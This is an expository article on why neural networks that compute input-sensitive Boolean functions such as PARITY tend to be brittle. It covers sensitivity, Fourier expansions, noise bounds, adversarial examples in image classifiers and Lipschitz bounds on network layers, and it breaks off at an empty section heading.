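# Why neural networks that compute input-sensitive functions tend to be brittle

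## Boolean functions, neural networks and kinds of perturbation

Computers that send data over a noisy line often append a parity bit to each message, an extra digit that makes the total number of ones even. The message 1001 contains two ones, so the sender appends a 0 and transmits 10010. If noise turns the second digit into a 1, the receiver gets 11010, which has three ones, and the odd count reveals the error. Changing any other single digit would also make the count odd, because each change moves it by one. A majority vote is much less sensitive to single errors. If one ballot out of 101 is recorded for the wrong candidate, the result changes only if the true count was 51 to 50 and the error took a vote from the winner.

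Majority and parity are both Boolean functions, which take a string of bits (zeros and ones) and return a single bit. Neural networks, the trained programs behind image recognition and language models, can compute either. But transformers, the kind of network used in current language models, learn majority well and have great trouble with parity. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) traces this trouble to a kind of fragility. It proves that when a transformer does compute a function like parity on long inputs, tiny changes to its internal numbers usually turn it into a different function.

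### Counting the flips that matter

There are 2ⁿ bit strings of length n. Two of them are Hamming neighbours if they differ in exactly one position, so every string has n neighbours. The sensitivity of a function f at a string x is the number of neighbours of x on which f gives a different output. It is 0 where no single flip matters and n where every flip does. The average sensitivity of f is the mean of this number over all 2ⁿ strings, and the maximum and minimum sensitivity are its largest and smallest values. With x⁽ⁱ⁾ for the string x with its i-th bit flipped:

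s(x, f) = the number of positions i for which f(x) ≠ f(x⁽ⁱ⁾)

average sensitivity of f = (1/2ⁿ) · Σₓ s(x, f)

Average sensitivity can also be calculated bit by bit. In the textbook *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, O'Donnell (2021) calls a bit pivotal at x if flipping it changes the output, and defines the bit's influence as the fraction of strings at which it is pivotal. The sum of the influences of all n bits, called the total influence, equals the average sensitivity because both count the pairs of a string and a bit pivotal at that string, then divide by the number of strings. The geneticist Penrose introduced influence in 1946 to measure a voter's power. The lawyer Banzhaf, who rediscovered it in 1965, sued a county board in New York after proving that its voting system gave some towns no influence.

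The strings can be pictured as the corners of an n-dimensional cube, with each edge joining two neighbours. A function's average sensitivity divided by n is the fraction of edges whose two ends receive different outputs. An ordinary cube (n = 3) has 12 edges. The outputs differ across all 12 for parity, 6 for a three-person majority vote, and 4 for the function that returns the first bit, so the average sensitivities are 3, 1.5 and 1.

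### PARITY, MAJORITY and FIRST

The functions PARITY and FIRST, conventionally written in capitals, recur throughout the research on transformers. PARITY computes whether the number of ones in a string is even. Flipping any bit changes the answer, so its sensitivity is n at every string of length n. FIRST returns only the first bit, so its sensitivity is 1 at every string, however long.

MAJORITY computes whether more than half the bits are ones. Let the number of bits n be odd, n = 2m + 1, and treat each bit as a vote. A single flip can change the result only if one side leads by one vote and the flip takes a vote from that side. The leading side then has m + 1 votes, so the sensitivity at such a string is m + 1, just over half of n. At every other string it is 0. The average sensitivity is n times the chance that a given vote is pivotal, meaning that flipping it changes the result. Under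 random votes, a vote is pivotal when the other n − 1 split evenly, and Bun (2022), in *Lecture Notes 2*, uses Stirling's approximation for factorials to put the chance of this at about 0.8/√n. The average sensitivity is therefore about 0.8√n. For strings of 101 bits, the numbers are as follows.

| Function | Average sensitivity | Minimum | Maximum | Strings with sensitivity 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
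| PARITY | 101 | 101 | 101 | none |
| MAJORITY | about 8 | 0 | 51 | about 84 per cent |
| FIRST | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |

With 10,001 bits, over 98 per cent of strings have sensitivity 0 under MAJORITY, while those near a tie have sensitivity 5,001.

Published values for that last figure differ. Hahn and Rofin (2024) give the sensitivity of MAJORITY as n whenever ones and zeros almost balance. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026), which Hahn co-wrote, gives the maximum as ⌊n/2⌋ + 1. The later value is correct. In 11100, for example, flipping any of the three ones gives zeros the majority, but flipping a zero only widens the ones' lead, so the sensitivity is 3, not 5. The error is about a factor of two, so it doesn't change the growth rates in the 2024 paper.

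If a coin toss decides the output at each string, a string and its neighbour disagree half the time, so the expected average sensitivity is n/2. PARITY has twice that, while MAJORITY and FIRST are far less sensitive than a typical Boolean function. O'Donnell proves that no monotone function, meaning one in which turning a 0 into a 1 can never turn the output from 1 to 0, has a higher average sensitivity than MAJORITY. If a function's average sensitivity is much above √n, turning a 0 into a 1 must therefore sometimes turn its output from 1 to 0, as it does half the time for PARITY.

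An average also leaves out how sensitivity varies from string to string. FIRST has a lower average than MAJORITY, but MAJORITY has exponentially many strings at which no single flip changes the output, and FIRST has none. Kövér and colleagues therefore work with what they call the sensitivity profile, the number of strings at each level of sensitivity. Whether a function has such insensitive strings matters for their theorem.

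A network returns a real number, not a bit, so Hahn and Rofin measure its sensitivity by adding up the squared changes in output from flipping each of the n input bits, scaled so that the sum agrees with the ordinary count when the outputs are −1 and 1. By this measure, the average of n bits (coded as −1 and 1) has a sensitivity of only 1/n, since each flip moves it by 2/n. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) argues that average sensitivity carries over badly from bits to the real-valued functions of deep learning, and that it fails to capture the simplicity that large language models show in practice. This objection is weak for PARITY and similar functions, because their inputs and correct outputs are bits, but it is stronger when people apply the same terms to ordinary text.

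### The parts of a network

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called weights. It works in layers. A layer takes a list of numbers (a vector of activations), multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds further constants, and applies a simple non-linear step, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights little by little to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are on a set of examples.

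A transformer first turns each symbol into a vector, its embedding, and adds a second vector that encodes the symbol's position. For a bit string, the network has one embedding for 0 and another for 1, and flipping a bit swaps one for the other. The distance between the two embeddings determines the size of this change.

The layers then mix information between positions by self-attention. For each position, the network computes a score for every position in the string, using the vectors at the two positions and some of its weights. It exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives positive shares that add up to 1. It then multiplies each position's vector by another weight matrix and averages the products, weighted by their shares. If the shares are equal across 101 positions, one flipped bit moves the average by only 1/101 as much as it would if that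 position had all the attention. FIRST needs nearly all of the attention on one position, whereas PARITY needs a flip at any position to change the output, which is difficult to achieve with an average.

Normalization is the remaining ingredient. A normalization layer subtracts the mean from a set of activations and divides by their spread. In the notation of Hahn and Rofin, where σ² is the variance of the activations in y:

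LayerNorm(y) = (y − mean(y)) / √(σ²(y) + ε)

The constant ε (epsilon) is either zero or a small positive number added to prevent division by zero. If a vector has two activations, 3 and −3, their spread is 3, and with ε = 0 the layer returns 1 and −1. If the activations are instead 0.001 and −0.001, with ε still 0, the layer again returns 1 and −1, so a difference of 0.002 becomes a difference of 2. With ε = 0.00001, the outputs would be only about 0.3 and −0.3. Dividing by a small spread magnifies differences, and a positive ε limits the magnification. Layer norm, used in transformers, computes the spread over the activations in one vector. Batch norm, common in image classifiers, computes it for each activation over a batch of examples.

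### Four questions about change

Researchers use the phrase "small perturbation" for changes of several kinds, and a result about one kind does not automatically hold for another.

Noise sensitivity measures how often random noise on the input changes a function's output. O'Donnell illustrates this with an election in which each vote has some chance of being misrecorded and the errors may change the outcome. Noise sensitivity is similar to average sensitivity, but *Average sensitivity and noise sensitivity of polynomial threshold functions* (2009) explains that average sensitivity concerns changes to one bit at a time, while noise changes a random set of bits together. The difference is clear in PARITY, where a second error cancels the first.

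An adversary, by contrast, picks the change that does the most damage within some limit on its size. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines the usual kind of adversarial example as an input that lies within distance ε of a correctly classified input but gets a different label from the classifier. (This ε is unrelated to the constant in layer norm.) Flipping ten random bits in a random 101-bit string changes the value of MAJORITY about 20 per cent of the time, whereas an adversary who flips ten bits that hold the majority value changes it about 95 per cent of the time. With PARITY, an adversary limited to one flip does no better than chance, because flipping any bit changes the value.

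Another kind of perturbation changes the network's weights and leaves the input fixed. The smallest example is a network with one weight w, which returns w·x for an input x. If w is 100 and x is 0.01, the output is 1. Adding 0.01 to the input doubles the output, while adding 0.01 to the weight raises it by only 0.0001. This network is therefore much more sensitive to changes in its input than to changes in its weight, and exchanging the two values would reverse this.

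Hahn and Rofin's theorem shows that transformers computing functions highly sensitive to their input bits are fragile under changes to their weights. It measures this fragility by sharpness, the average squared change in the network's output when all the weights together take a short step in a random direction. The result holds for long inputs and for transformers wide enough for their depth. Because the theorem assumes sensitivity to the input bits, it is not proof that such networks break under noisy inputs. Kövér and colleagues also treat the two kinds of perturbation separately, with different results for stability "with respect to parameters" and "with respect to inputs".

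This leaves open whether the output should have changed. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) found in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that image networks are too sensitive to changes irrelevant to the task and also too insensitive to many relevant ones. Tramèr and colleagues show a handwritten 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change, so a classifier that still labels it "3" is stable but wrong.

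Language models make the same mistake with words. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, gave six models of that year 50 programming problems and swapped a decisive word, such as "max" for "min". The swap changed which program was correct, but only 54 per cent of the models' answers departed from the solution to the original problem. Even that figure overstates how often the models adapted to the change, because an answer counted as different if it failed the original problem's tests, and a broken program failed them too.

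Some tasks require a network to be sensitive to some changes in its input and insensitive to others. A QR code contains redundant information so that a scanner can read it despite dirt and scratches. *Learning Moderately Input-Sensitive Functions* (2025) reports that a transformer trained to decode QR codes became sensitive to the essential part of the pattern and insensitive to the redundant part.

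Brittleness therefore means a response that is unwanted or out of proportion to the change that caused it, not just any change in output. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language models by testing them only with edits, such as typos and stray spaces, that keep the correct answer the same and remove nothing needed to find it. These edits lowered average scores by up to about 21 per cent, and the loss counts as brittleness because the correct answers had not changed.

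A network that computes PARITY must change its answer when a bit flips, so this sensitivity is not brittleness. The network would be brittle if a slight change to its weights made it give the wrong parity, or if it treated its bits as real numbers and changed its answer when it received 0.98 instead of 1. Noise that flips whole bits is harder to classify, because the network may correctly compute the parity of the string it received but give the wrong parity for the original string. A check digit relies on this sensitivity to detect errors. If the task depends on the original string, however, the error comes from the function itself, and computing the function more accurately would not prevent it.

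## What a function's sensitivity implies about noisy inputs

When noise flips some of the input bits, all networks that compute the same function have the same risk of a wrong answer. The function's average sensitivity gives an upper bound on this risk, and writing the function as a weighted sum of parities gives the exact value.

### Functions as sums of parities

For this purpose it helps to write the bit 0 as the number 1 and the bit 1 as −1, and to use 1 and −1 for the two outputs as well. The product of all n bits is then 1 if the number of ones is even and −1 if it is odd, so PARITY is x₁x₂···xₙ. FIRST is x₁. A majority vote among three bits is slightly more complicated:

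MAJORITY(x₁, x₂, x₃) = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃

Each term is a coefficient times the parity of some subset of the bits. Every Boolean function has exactly one expression of this kind, its Fourier expansion. With c(S) for the coefficient of the subset S, it reads:

f(x) = Σ c(S) · (product of the bits in S), summed over all subsets S

The expansion is useful because different parities are uncorrelated. Multiplying the parities of two different subsets gives the parity of the bits that belong to exactly one of the subsets, which is 1 for half of all strings and −1 for the other half. Squaring f and averaging over all strings therefore removes the cross terms and leaves the sum of the squared coefficients. Since f² is always 1, this sum is 1, and each squared coefficient can be treated as its subset's share of the total. In the three-person vote, each of the four subsets has a share of ¼.

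Average sensitivity is the average size of the subsets, weighted by these shares:

average sensitivity of f = Σ |S| · c(S)²

Here |S| is the number of bits in S. The formula follows from the effect of flipping a single bit i, which changes the sign of every product that contains the bit and leaves the others the same. Half the difference between the old and new values of f is therefore the sum of the terms that contain bit i. This half-difference is 1 or −1 if the bit is pivotal and 0 if it is not, so its average square equals the bit's influence. Because the cross terms average to zero, the average square also equals the sum of c(S)² over the subsets that contain bit i. Summing the influences of all n bits counts each subset once for every bit in it, which gives the formula. For the three-person vote, the result is (1 + 1 + 1 + 3)/4 = 1.5, the same as from counting edges of the cube.

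O'Donnell credits this formula to Hurst, Miller and Muzio, who published it in 1982. In 1988 Kahn, Kalai and Linial, in *The Influence of Variables on Boolean Functions*, used the expansion to prove the much harder result that if a function returns each output for half of all strings, at least one bit has an influence of at least a constant times (log n)/n. Friedgut, in *KKL's influence on me*, calls the paper a landmark and says that its use of Fourier analysis shaped the field. It follows from the result that a fair vote, in which all bits have equal influence and the two outcomes are equally likely, has an average sensitivity of at least a constant times log n. The average sensitivity of fair votes must therefore grow with the length of the string, unlike that of FIRST, which stays at 1.

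*Lectures on noise sensitivity and percolation* describes noise-sensitive functions as high-frequency and stable ones as low-frequency.

In the terms of these 2011 lectures, PARITY has the highest possible frequency because its whole share falls on the largest subset, while FIRST has its whole share on a single bit. MAJORITY is mostly low-frequency, since with 101 bits nearly two-thirds of its share falls on single bits. Its average subset size is 8 only because a small part of the rest falls on very large subsets.

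### How often noise changes the answer

If all input strings are equally likely and noise flips each bit independently with probability p, the chance that the output changes is at most p times the function's average sensitivity.

We can prove this by applying the noise one bit at a time, in order. The final output can differ from the original only if at least one of the n steps changes it. Step i changes it only if the noise flips bit i, which has probability p, and bit i is pivotal in the current string. Random flips leave a uniformly random string uniformly random, so bit i is pivotal with probability equal to its influence. Step i therefore changes the output with probability p times that influence, and summing over the n steps gives the bound.

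O'Donnell, who sets this bound as an exercise, also gives an exact formula. The product of k bits changes sign if an odd number of them flip, which has probability ½(1 − (1 − 2p)ᵏ). Weighting each subset by its share gives:

chance that the output changes = Σ c(S)² · ½(1 − (1 − 2p)^|S|)

The table applies both results to strings of 100 bits with p = 0.01, so noise flips one bit on average. The figures are direct calculations, not published findings or measurements of a network. For MAJORITY, a 50–50 tie counts as no majority.

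| Function | Average sensitivity | Upper bound | Exact chance of a changed output |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY | 100 | 1 | 0.43 |
| MAJORITY | 8.0 | 0.080 | 0.054 |
| FIRST | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Even when 99 per cent of the bits are unchanged, a network that computes PARITY perfectly would therefore give the wrong answer for the original string 43 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

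For MAJORITY, the exact chance rises with the length of the string, but only to a limit of (1/π) · arccos(1 − 2p), or about 0.064 at this noise level. The upper bound keeps growing, reaching 0.8 for 10,001 bits, because it weights each subset in proportion to its size. The noise already makes the parity of a very large subset close to random, so making the subset larger adds almost nothing to the exact chance.

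The bound is much tighter when noise is rare. At p = 0.001, it gives 0.1 for PARITY on 100 bits, and the exact chance is 0.091. High average sensitivity also guarantees a minimum chance that noise changes the output. O'Donnell shows that when noise flips one bit on average (p = 1/n), this chance is at least 0.43 times the average sensitivity divided by n. If a function returns its two outputs equally often, noise changes its output with probability at least p, the value for FIRST.

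All these figures are averages over strings, and for MAJORITY individual strings differ widely. If a string has 51 ones and 50 zeros, noise of 1 per cent changes the result about 27 per cent of the time. If it has 60 ones and 41 zeros, the same noise almost never changes the result.

A trained network may not compute its target function exactly. *Trapped by Simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026) extends the bound to this case. If a network is wrong on a fraction ε of clean strings, and the function it has actually learned has average sensitivity s, it is wrong on at most a fraction ε + p·s of noisy strings. This is because the network gets a noisy string wrong only if the noise changed its answer or its answer was already wrong on the clean string. Low sensitivity therefore helps only if ε is also small. A network that answers "even" to every string has a sensitivity of 0, so noise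 never changes its answer, but it is wrong on about half of all strings.

### A bound from maximum sensitivity

*Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions* (Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound that uses the maximum sensitivity s instead of the average. The chance of a changed output is at most ½(1 − (1 − 2p)^(s²)), where p is the flip probability.

The proof uses the function's degree d, which is the size of the largest subset with a non-zero coefficient. In the exact formula, no subset contributes more than it would if it had size d, so the chance is at most ½(1 − (1 − 2p)^d). Huang (2019) proved the remaining step, that d is at most s², in *Induced subgraphs of hypercubes and a proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture*.

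Huang proved that any set of more than half the corners of the n-dimensional cube includes one with at least √n neighbours in the same set. Gotsman and Linial had already found in 1992 that this would be enough to show that a function's sensitivity is at least the square root of its degree. Suppose the expansion of f includes the parity of all n bits. Then f can't agree with PARITY on exactly half of all strings, because that parity's coefficient would then be zero. So either the strings on which the two agree or those on which they disagree make up more than half the corners, and some corner in that larger set has at least √n neighbours in it. Neighbours have different parities, so f must also differ between neighbours in this set, which gives it a sensitivity of at least √n at that corner. If the degree d is less than n, fixing the bits outside a largest subset whose parity appears in the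 expansion reduces the problem to d bits.

To prove the claim about corners, Huang builds a matrix with a row and a column for every corner. Its entries are 1 or −1 where two corners are neighbours and 0 elsewhere. He chooses the signs so that the square of the matrix is n times the identity matrix. Half of its eigenvalues (the factors by which a matrix stretches certain vectors) are √n, and the other half are −√n. Deleting the rows and columns of fewer than half the corners leaves a matrix with an eigenvalue of at least √n. No eigenvalue of this smaller matrix can exceed the largest number of non-zero entries in a row. Those entries mark a corner's remaining neighbours, so at least one remaining corner has √n or more of them.

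Huang's theorem usually gives a weak bound on the effect of noise. The average sensitivity can't exceed the maximum, s, so p·s is also an upper bound, and it is tighter when noise is rare. With s = 3 and p = 0.01, p·s is 0.03, while the bound from Huang's theorem is 0.083. For MAJORITY on 100 bits, where s is 51, both bounds are about 0.5, roughly nine times the true value. Huang's theorem is more informative about the function's structure. For instance, if no string has more than three pivotal bits, the function's expansion can't contain the parity of ten or more bits.

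### Inputs that are not exactly bits

Networks take real numbers as inputs, so noise may turn a 1 into 0.9 without flipping it to −1. The Fourier expansion still gives an output, because its sums and products work for any real numbers. The resulting function is called the multilinear extension, which is the product of all the inputs for PARITY and the first input for FIRST.

If all inputs but one stay fixed, this extension is a straight line in the remaining input. Moving that input from −1 to 1, a distance of 2, changes the output by 2 or −2 if the bit is pivotal and by 0 otherwise, so the slope is 1, −1 or 0. The gradient is the list of these slopes for all n inputs, so its squared length (the sum of the squared slopes) at any bit string is the number of pivotal bits, which is the sensitivity at that string. For PARITY on 100 bits, the gradient has length 10 at every bit string, and for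 FIRST it has length 1.

A calculation from the definitions, again not a published finding, shows the effect of this steepness. If each of 100 clean inputs has an independent Gaussian (normally distributed) error added to it, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the output of FIRST has a variance of 0.01. For PARITY, the square of each factor in the product averages 1.01, so the variance of the output is 1.01¹⁰⁰ − 1, or about 1.7. The size of the product should be 1, but about two-thirds of the time it lies between 0.2 and 1.7.

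Yet the sign of the product, which alone determines the parity, is almost never wrong. It can change only if an input crosses zero, which would take an error of at least ten standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 0.5, zero is only two standard deviations away, and each input crosses it with a probability of 2.3 per cent. FIRST then has the wrong sign 2.3 per cent of the time. PARITY is wrong whenever an odd number of inputs cross zero, which happens about 49.5 per cent of the time.

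The distinction between the value and the sign also matters for adversarial inputs. Moving every input 5 per cent of the way towards zero shrinks PARITY's output from 1 to 0.006, but the sign, and therefore the answer, is still right. To change the sign, an adversary has to push some input past zero, a distance of at least 1, and the same is true for FIRST. So although PARITY is the most sensitive function on 100 bits and compounds small input errors far more than FIRST does, its nearest adversarial example is no closer.

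### Rounding the inputs first

A network could avoid even the large swings in PARITY's output. The multilinear extension is only one of many continuous functions that agree with PARITY on clean bits, and the network could compute a different one. For example, it could round each input to the nearest clean bit before combining them. Its output would then have a gradient of zero around every bit string, although the sensitivity there is still 100.

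A network can approximate rounding with a steep step. Suppose it replaces each of 100 inputs x with tanh(kx) and multiplies the results, where tanh is a smooth S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1, and k sets the steepness. If every input has slipped from 1 to 0.9, the plain product falls to 0.00003, but with k = 5 the product of the rounded inputs is 0.976. With k = 2 the step is so shallow that even clean inputs of 1 become 0.964 each, and their product is only 0.026. PARITY's sensitivity therefore affects the rounding step too, because the tiny errors left in each input compound. The steepness needed grows slowly with the number of inputs. For 10,000 inputs, a k of a little over 7 works as well as k = 5 does for 100.

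Keeping the response exactly flat around −1 and 1 also requires a steep slope between them. To stay constant within a distance m of both points, the response must rise by 2 across the remaining gap of 2(1 − m), so its slope there must reach at least 1/(1 − m). A tolerance of 0.5 requires a slope of 2, and a tolerance of 0.9 requires a slope of 10. The usual activation functions have slopes of at most 1, so the extra steepness has to come from one large weight or from weights that multiply across several layers. A steeper slope does not help with the larger Gaussian noise above, because an input that has crossed zero rounds to the wrong bit.

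*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) shows that restricting a network's weight matrices so that no layer can magnify a change in its input can leave its guaranteed robustness far below the best possible. Robustness here means how far all the inputs can move at once without changing the network's answer. With bits coded as 0 and 1, this distance can be at most ½, and there is always some function that achieves it without magnifying changes. But for any non-constant function of n bits that depends only on the number of ones, such as PARITY or MAJORITY, there is a set of bit strings on which no network restricted this way can guarantee a distance above 1/(2n), which is 0.005 for 100 bits.

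MAJORITY shows where this number comes from. Under the restriction, the weights on the 100 inputs can add up to at most 1, so a unit that treats all inputs alike can do no better than take their average. The average is 0.51 for a string with 51 ones and 0.50 for a string with 50, and the cut-off is halfway between. Lowering every input by 0.005 brings the first average down to the cut-off. The network could flatten its response near 0 and 1 without large weights by cutting off the ends of each input's range, but this would shrink the gap between the two averages further. To turn a gap of 0.01 into outputs of 0 and 1, one or more later layers must together magnify it at least a hundredfold.

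## Adversarial examples and the size of the weights, from 2013

In 2013, researchers found that image classifiers fail on pictures that have been changed too slightly for a person to notice. This made it important to know how far a network's layers can magnify a small change in the input. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) started from a picture that a network labelled correctly, chose a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the network assign that label. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples.

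Szegedy and colleagues searched for adversarial examples by holding the network's weights fixed and adjusting the pixels, the reverse of training. They minimized a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the wrong label, keeping every pixel within its legal range. They looked for the weighting that gave the smallest change that still produced the wrong label.

The search succeeded on every picture tested, in every network. For AlexNet, a well-known classifier of photographs, the average distortion was 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. That is less than two of the 255 steps in a digital image, yet distortions this small made the network label various photographs "ostrich".

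Random noise did far less damage than adversarial distortions. One small network correctly labelled all its training pictures from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. A distortion of about 0.058 per pixel, computed separately for each picture, reduced its accuracy to zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 caused errors on only 5 per cent of the pictures.

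Distortions made to fool one network could also fool another. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of the digits, made adversarial examples against the first, and enlarged the distortion to 0.1. The second network misclassified 43 per cent of these examples, but only 2.7 per cent of pictures with random noise of the same size.

### The product of the layers' norms

To measure this instability, Szegedy and colleagues calculated the most that each layer can stretch a change in its input and multiplied the results. The product is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant L, the largest possible ratio of the change in the output to the change in the input, with both measured as ordinary lengths.

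Suppose someone adds a change r to the input. The first layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W₁, adds constants and replaces negative numbers with zero. The constants are the same with and without the change, so they cancel. The spectral norm of a matrix, written ‖W₁‖, is the most by which it can stretch any vector, so after the multiplication the two versions differ by at most ‖W₁‖ times the length of r. Replacing negative numbers with zero never moves two numbers further apart. The second layer receives this difference and can stretch it by at most ‖W₂‖, and so on through all K layers:

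L ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_K‖

Szegedy and colleagues calculated upper bounds on the Lipschitz constants of AlexNet's eight layers, ranging from 2.75 to 11. The product of these bounds is about 790,000, excluding the normalization layers. *Parseval Networks* (2017), an early attempt to train networks with small Lipschitz constants, notes that a network's constant can grow exponentially with depth.

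A bound on L becomes a guarantee when combined with the margin, which is the correct label's lead over its strongest rival in the network's outputs. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, prove the guarantee as follows. A change r moves the whole list of outputs by at most L‖r‖. It does the most harm if the correct label's output falls by some amount a while the rival's rises by b, where a² + b² is at most (L‖r‖)². The sum a + b is largest when the two are equal, and it is then √2 · L‖r‖. As long as this is less than the margin, the correct label stays ahead. No change can therefore alter the label if

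‖r‖ < margin / (√2 · L)

If a network has five layers, each with a spectral norm of 3, the product of the norms is 3⁵ = 243. For a picture with a margin of 1, the guaranteed distance is then 1/(√2 · 243), or about 0.003. Changing one pixel by a single step out of 255 moves the picture by about 0.004, which is already outside the guarantee. With ten such layers, the distance would be about 0.00001.

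A change of 0.004 would not necessarily fool the network. Szegedy and colleagues stressed that large bounds don't prove that adversarial examples exist, although small bounds rule them out. In an ordinarily trained image classifier, Tsuzuku and colleagues found that the median guaranteed distance was 0.012, while the median change that an actual attack needed was 0.97, about 80 times as much. Most of the gap came from multiplying the layers' norms, which gave a figure about 40 times the steepest slope they could find in the network.

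The product of the layers' norms is such a loose upper bound because a change can grow by that much only if the direction each layer stretches most comes out aligned with the direction the next layer stretches most. For example, if one layer multiplies its two inputs by 3 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 3, the product of the norms is 9, but the two layers together shrink every change to 0.3 of its size. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, call such exact alignment unlikely in practice, and add that the product doesn't account for the non-linear steps.

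### Worst-case and random directions

Networks can withstand a lot of random noise and still fail under a tiny adversarial change because the noise and the change point in different directions. The simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and checks the sign of the total. Its decision boundary, the set of inputs where the total is zero, is flat. The shortest path to the boundary runs along the weight vector, w. A step in any other direction moves the input closer to the boundary only to the extent that the step lines up with that path.

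A random direction is nearly perpendicular to w. The squared components of a vector of length 1 add up to 1, and in a random direction each of the d squared components has an expected value of 1/d, so the component along w is typically about 1/√d in size. A random change must therefore be about √d times as long as the shortest change that reaches the boundary. For photographs with 150,000 inputs, the factor is nearly 400.

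These are typical figures, and a cautious user might want noise that almost never changes the label. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) allows random noise to change the label at most 1 per cent of the time. Under that limit, it finds that a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs withstands noise at least 15 times as large as the worst-case change. The typical factor would be 50.

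Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reached a similar conclusion for attacks that may change every pixel by up to a fixed amount ε. If the average size of the weights is m, an attacker who moves each of n pixels by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the total by εmn. If the signs of the changes were random, most of the contributions would cancel, leaving a change of about εm√n for weights of similar size. Many imperceptible changes therefore add up to a large one, even without unusual non-linear behaviour.

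Their attack on deeper networks treats the network as linear near the picture. It calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, this single step made one network misclassify 89.4 per cent of the digits. Training the network on such examples cut the error rate to 17.9 per cent. Training it on random noise of the same size left the rate at 86 to 90 per cent, because random noise rarely points in a harmful direction, so the network learns little about those directions.

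Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied attacks between the random and the worst case, in which the attacker chooses the worst change within a random subspace of m dimensions. They proved that the attacker needs about √(d/m) times the shortest distance, or about 10 times if the subspace has 1 per cent of the dimensions. They extended the result to slightly curved boundaries and tested it on four image classifiers. The distances they measured were on average within 10 per cent of the prediction, which suggests that the boundaries near real pictures are fairly flat.

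PARITY's boundary is not flat. For a string of 100 bits, coded as 1s and −1s, it lies at distance 1 in each of 100 perpendicular directions, because moving any one input past zero changes the parity. FIRST's boundary lies in only one of those directions. This is why the larger Gaussian noise considered earlier makes PARITY wrong much more often than FIRST, although the nearest boundary is equally far away for both. High sensitivity removes much of the protection that high dimension gives against random noise.

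### Whether large weights cause brittleness

Large weights don't by themselves make a network brittle, though the product bound seems to suggest that they do. Multiplying all the last layer's weights and constants by ten raises its spectral norm tenfold, and with it the network's Lipschitz constant. But every output also rises tenfold, so the same output is still the largest and no decision boundary moves. In the five-layer example, L grows from 243 to 2,430 and the margin from 1 to 10, so the guaranteed distance is still 0.003. Only the network's confidence changes. With two labels, the probability of the chosen label rises from 73 per cent to 99.995 per cent.

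The label's robustness depends on the ratio of the margin to the slope. Smaller weights help only if they shrink the slope by a larger factor than the margin.

Szegedy and colleagues trained linear classifiers of handwritten digits with weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights. When they raised the penalty from 0.0001 to 1, the distortion needed to reduce accuracy to zero rose from 0.062 to 0.14, but the error on unaltered test digits also rose, from 7.4 to 20 per cent. Rescaling a linear classifier doesn't move its boundaries, so the gain must have come from a change in the weights' relative sizes rather than their overall size.

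In deeper networks, penalties on the weights have sometimes failed to improve resistance to adversarial examples. Tsuzuku and colleagues used four methods to train a 16-layer network to read photographs of house numbers, then attacked each trained version with increasingly large changes to the photographs. The table shows the percentage of photographs each version read correctly.

| Training method | No attack | Length 0.2 | Length 0.5 | Length 1.0 |
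|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 98.3 | 72.4 | 21.0 | 2.0 |
| Penalty on spectral norms | 98.3 | 73.7 | 20.4 | 1.4 |
| Parseval network | 98.3 | 71.4 | 17.9 | 0.9 |
| Lipschitz-margin training | 96.4 | 86.9 | 55.1 | 17.7 |

The two methods that restrain the weight matrices did no better than ordinary weight decay. Tsuzuku and colleagues explain that the network's batch norm layers cancelled the restraint. Their own method counts those layers in L and targets the ratio directly. During training it adds √2 · cL to the output of every wrong label, where c is the distance they want to guarantee, so the network can reduce its loss only by making its margin large enough relative to its slope. In the smaller classifier described above, this raised the median guaranteed distance from 0.012 to 1.02. Setting c too high can push the network toward giving the same answer to every picture, since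 no change to the picture would then change the answer.

The distribution of the weights matters as well as their size. A 100-by-100 matrix that leaves every vector unchanged has a spectral norm of 1, and the squares of its entries add up to 100. Another matrix with the same sum of squares can stretch a single direction by 10 and map all the others to zero. Weight decay penalizes the two equally, but an attacker can change the second matrix's output ten times as much with a perturbation of the same size. Barsbey and colleagues found this pattern in networks whose weights are easy to compress, meaning that a few neurons or directions dominate each layer. These networks were more vulnerable to attack across several architectures and datasets, even when training included adversarial examples.

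These results all concern changes to the input. Two networks that compute the same function can still differ in how sensitive they are to changes in their weights. Suppose someone multiplies the first layer's weights and constants by ten and divides the second layer's weights by ten. The network computes the same function as before, with the same product of norms and the same adversarial examples. But the second layer now receives activations ten times as large, so adding 0.01 to one of its weights changes its output ten times as much.

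### Training with a limit on the slope

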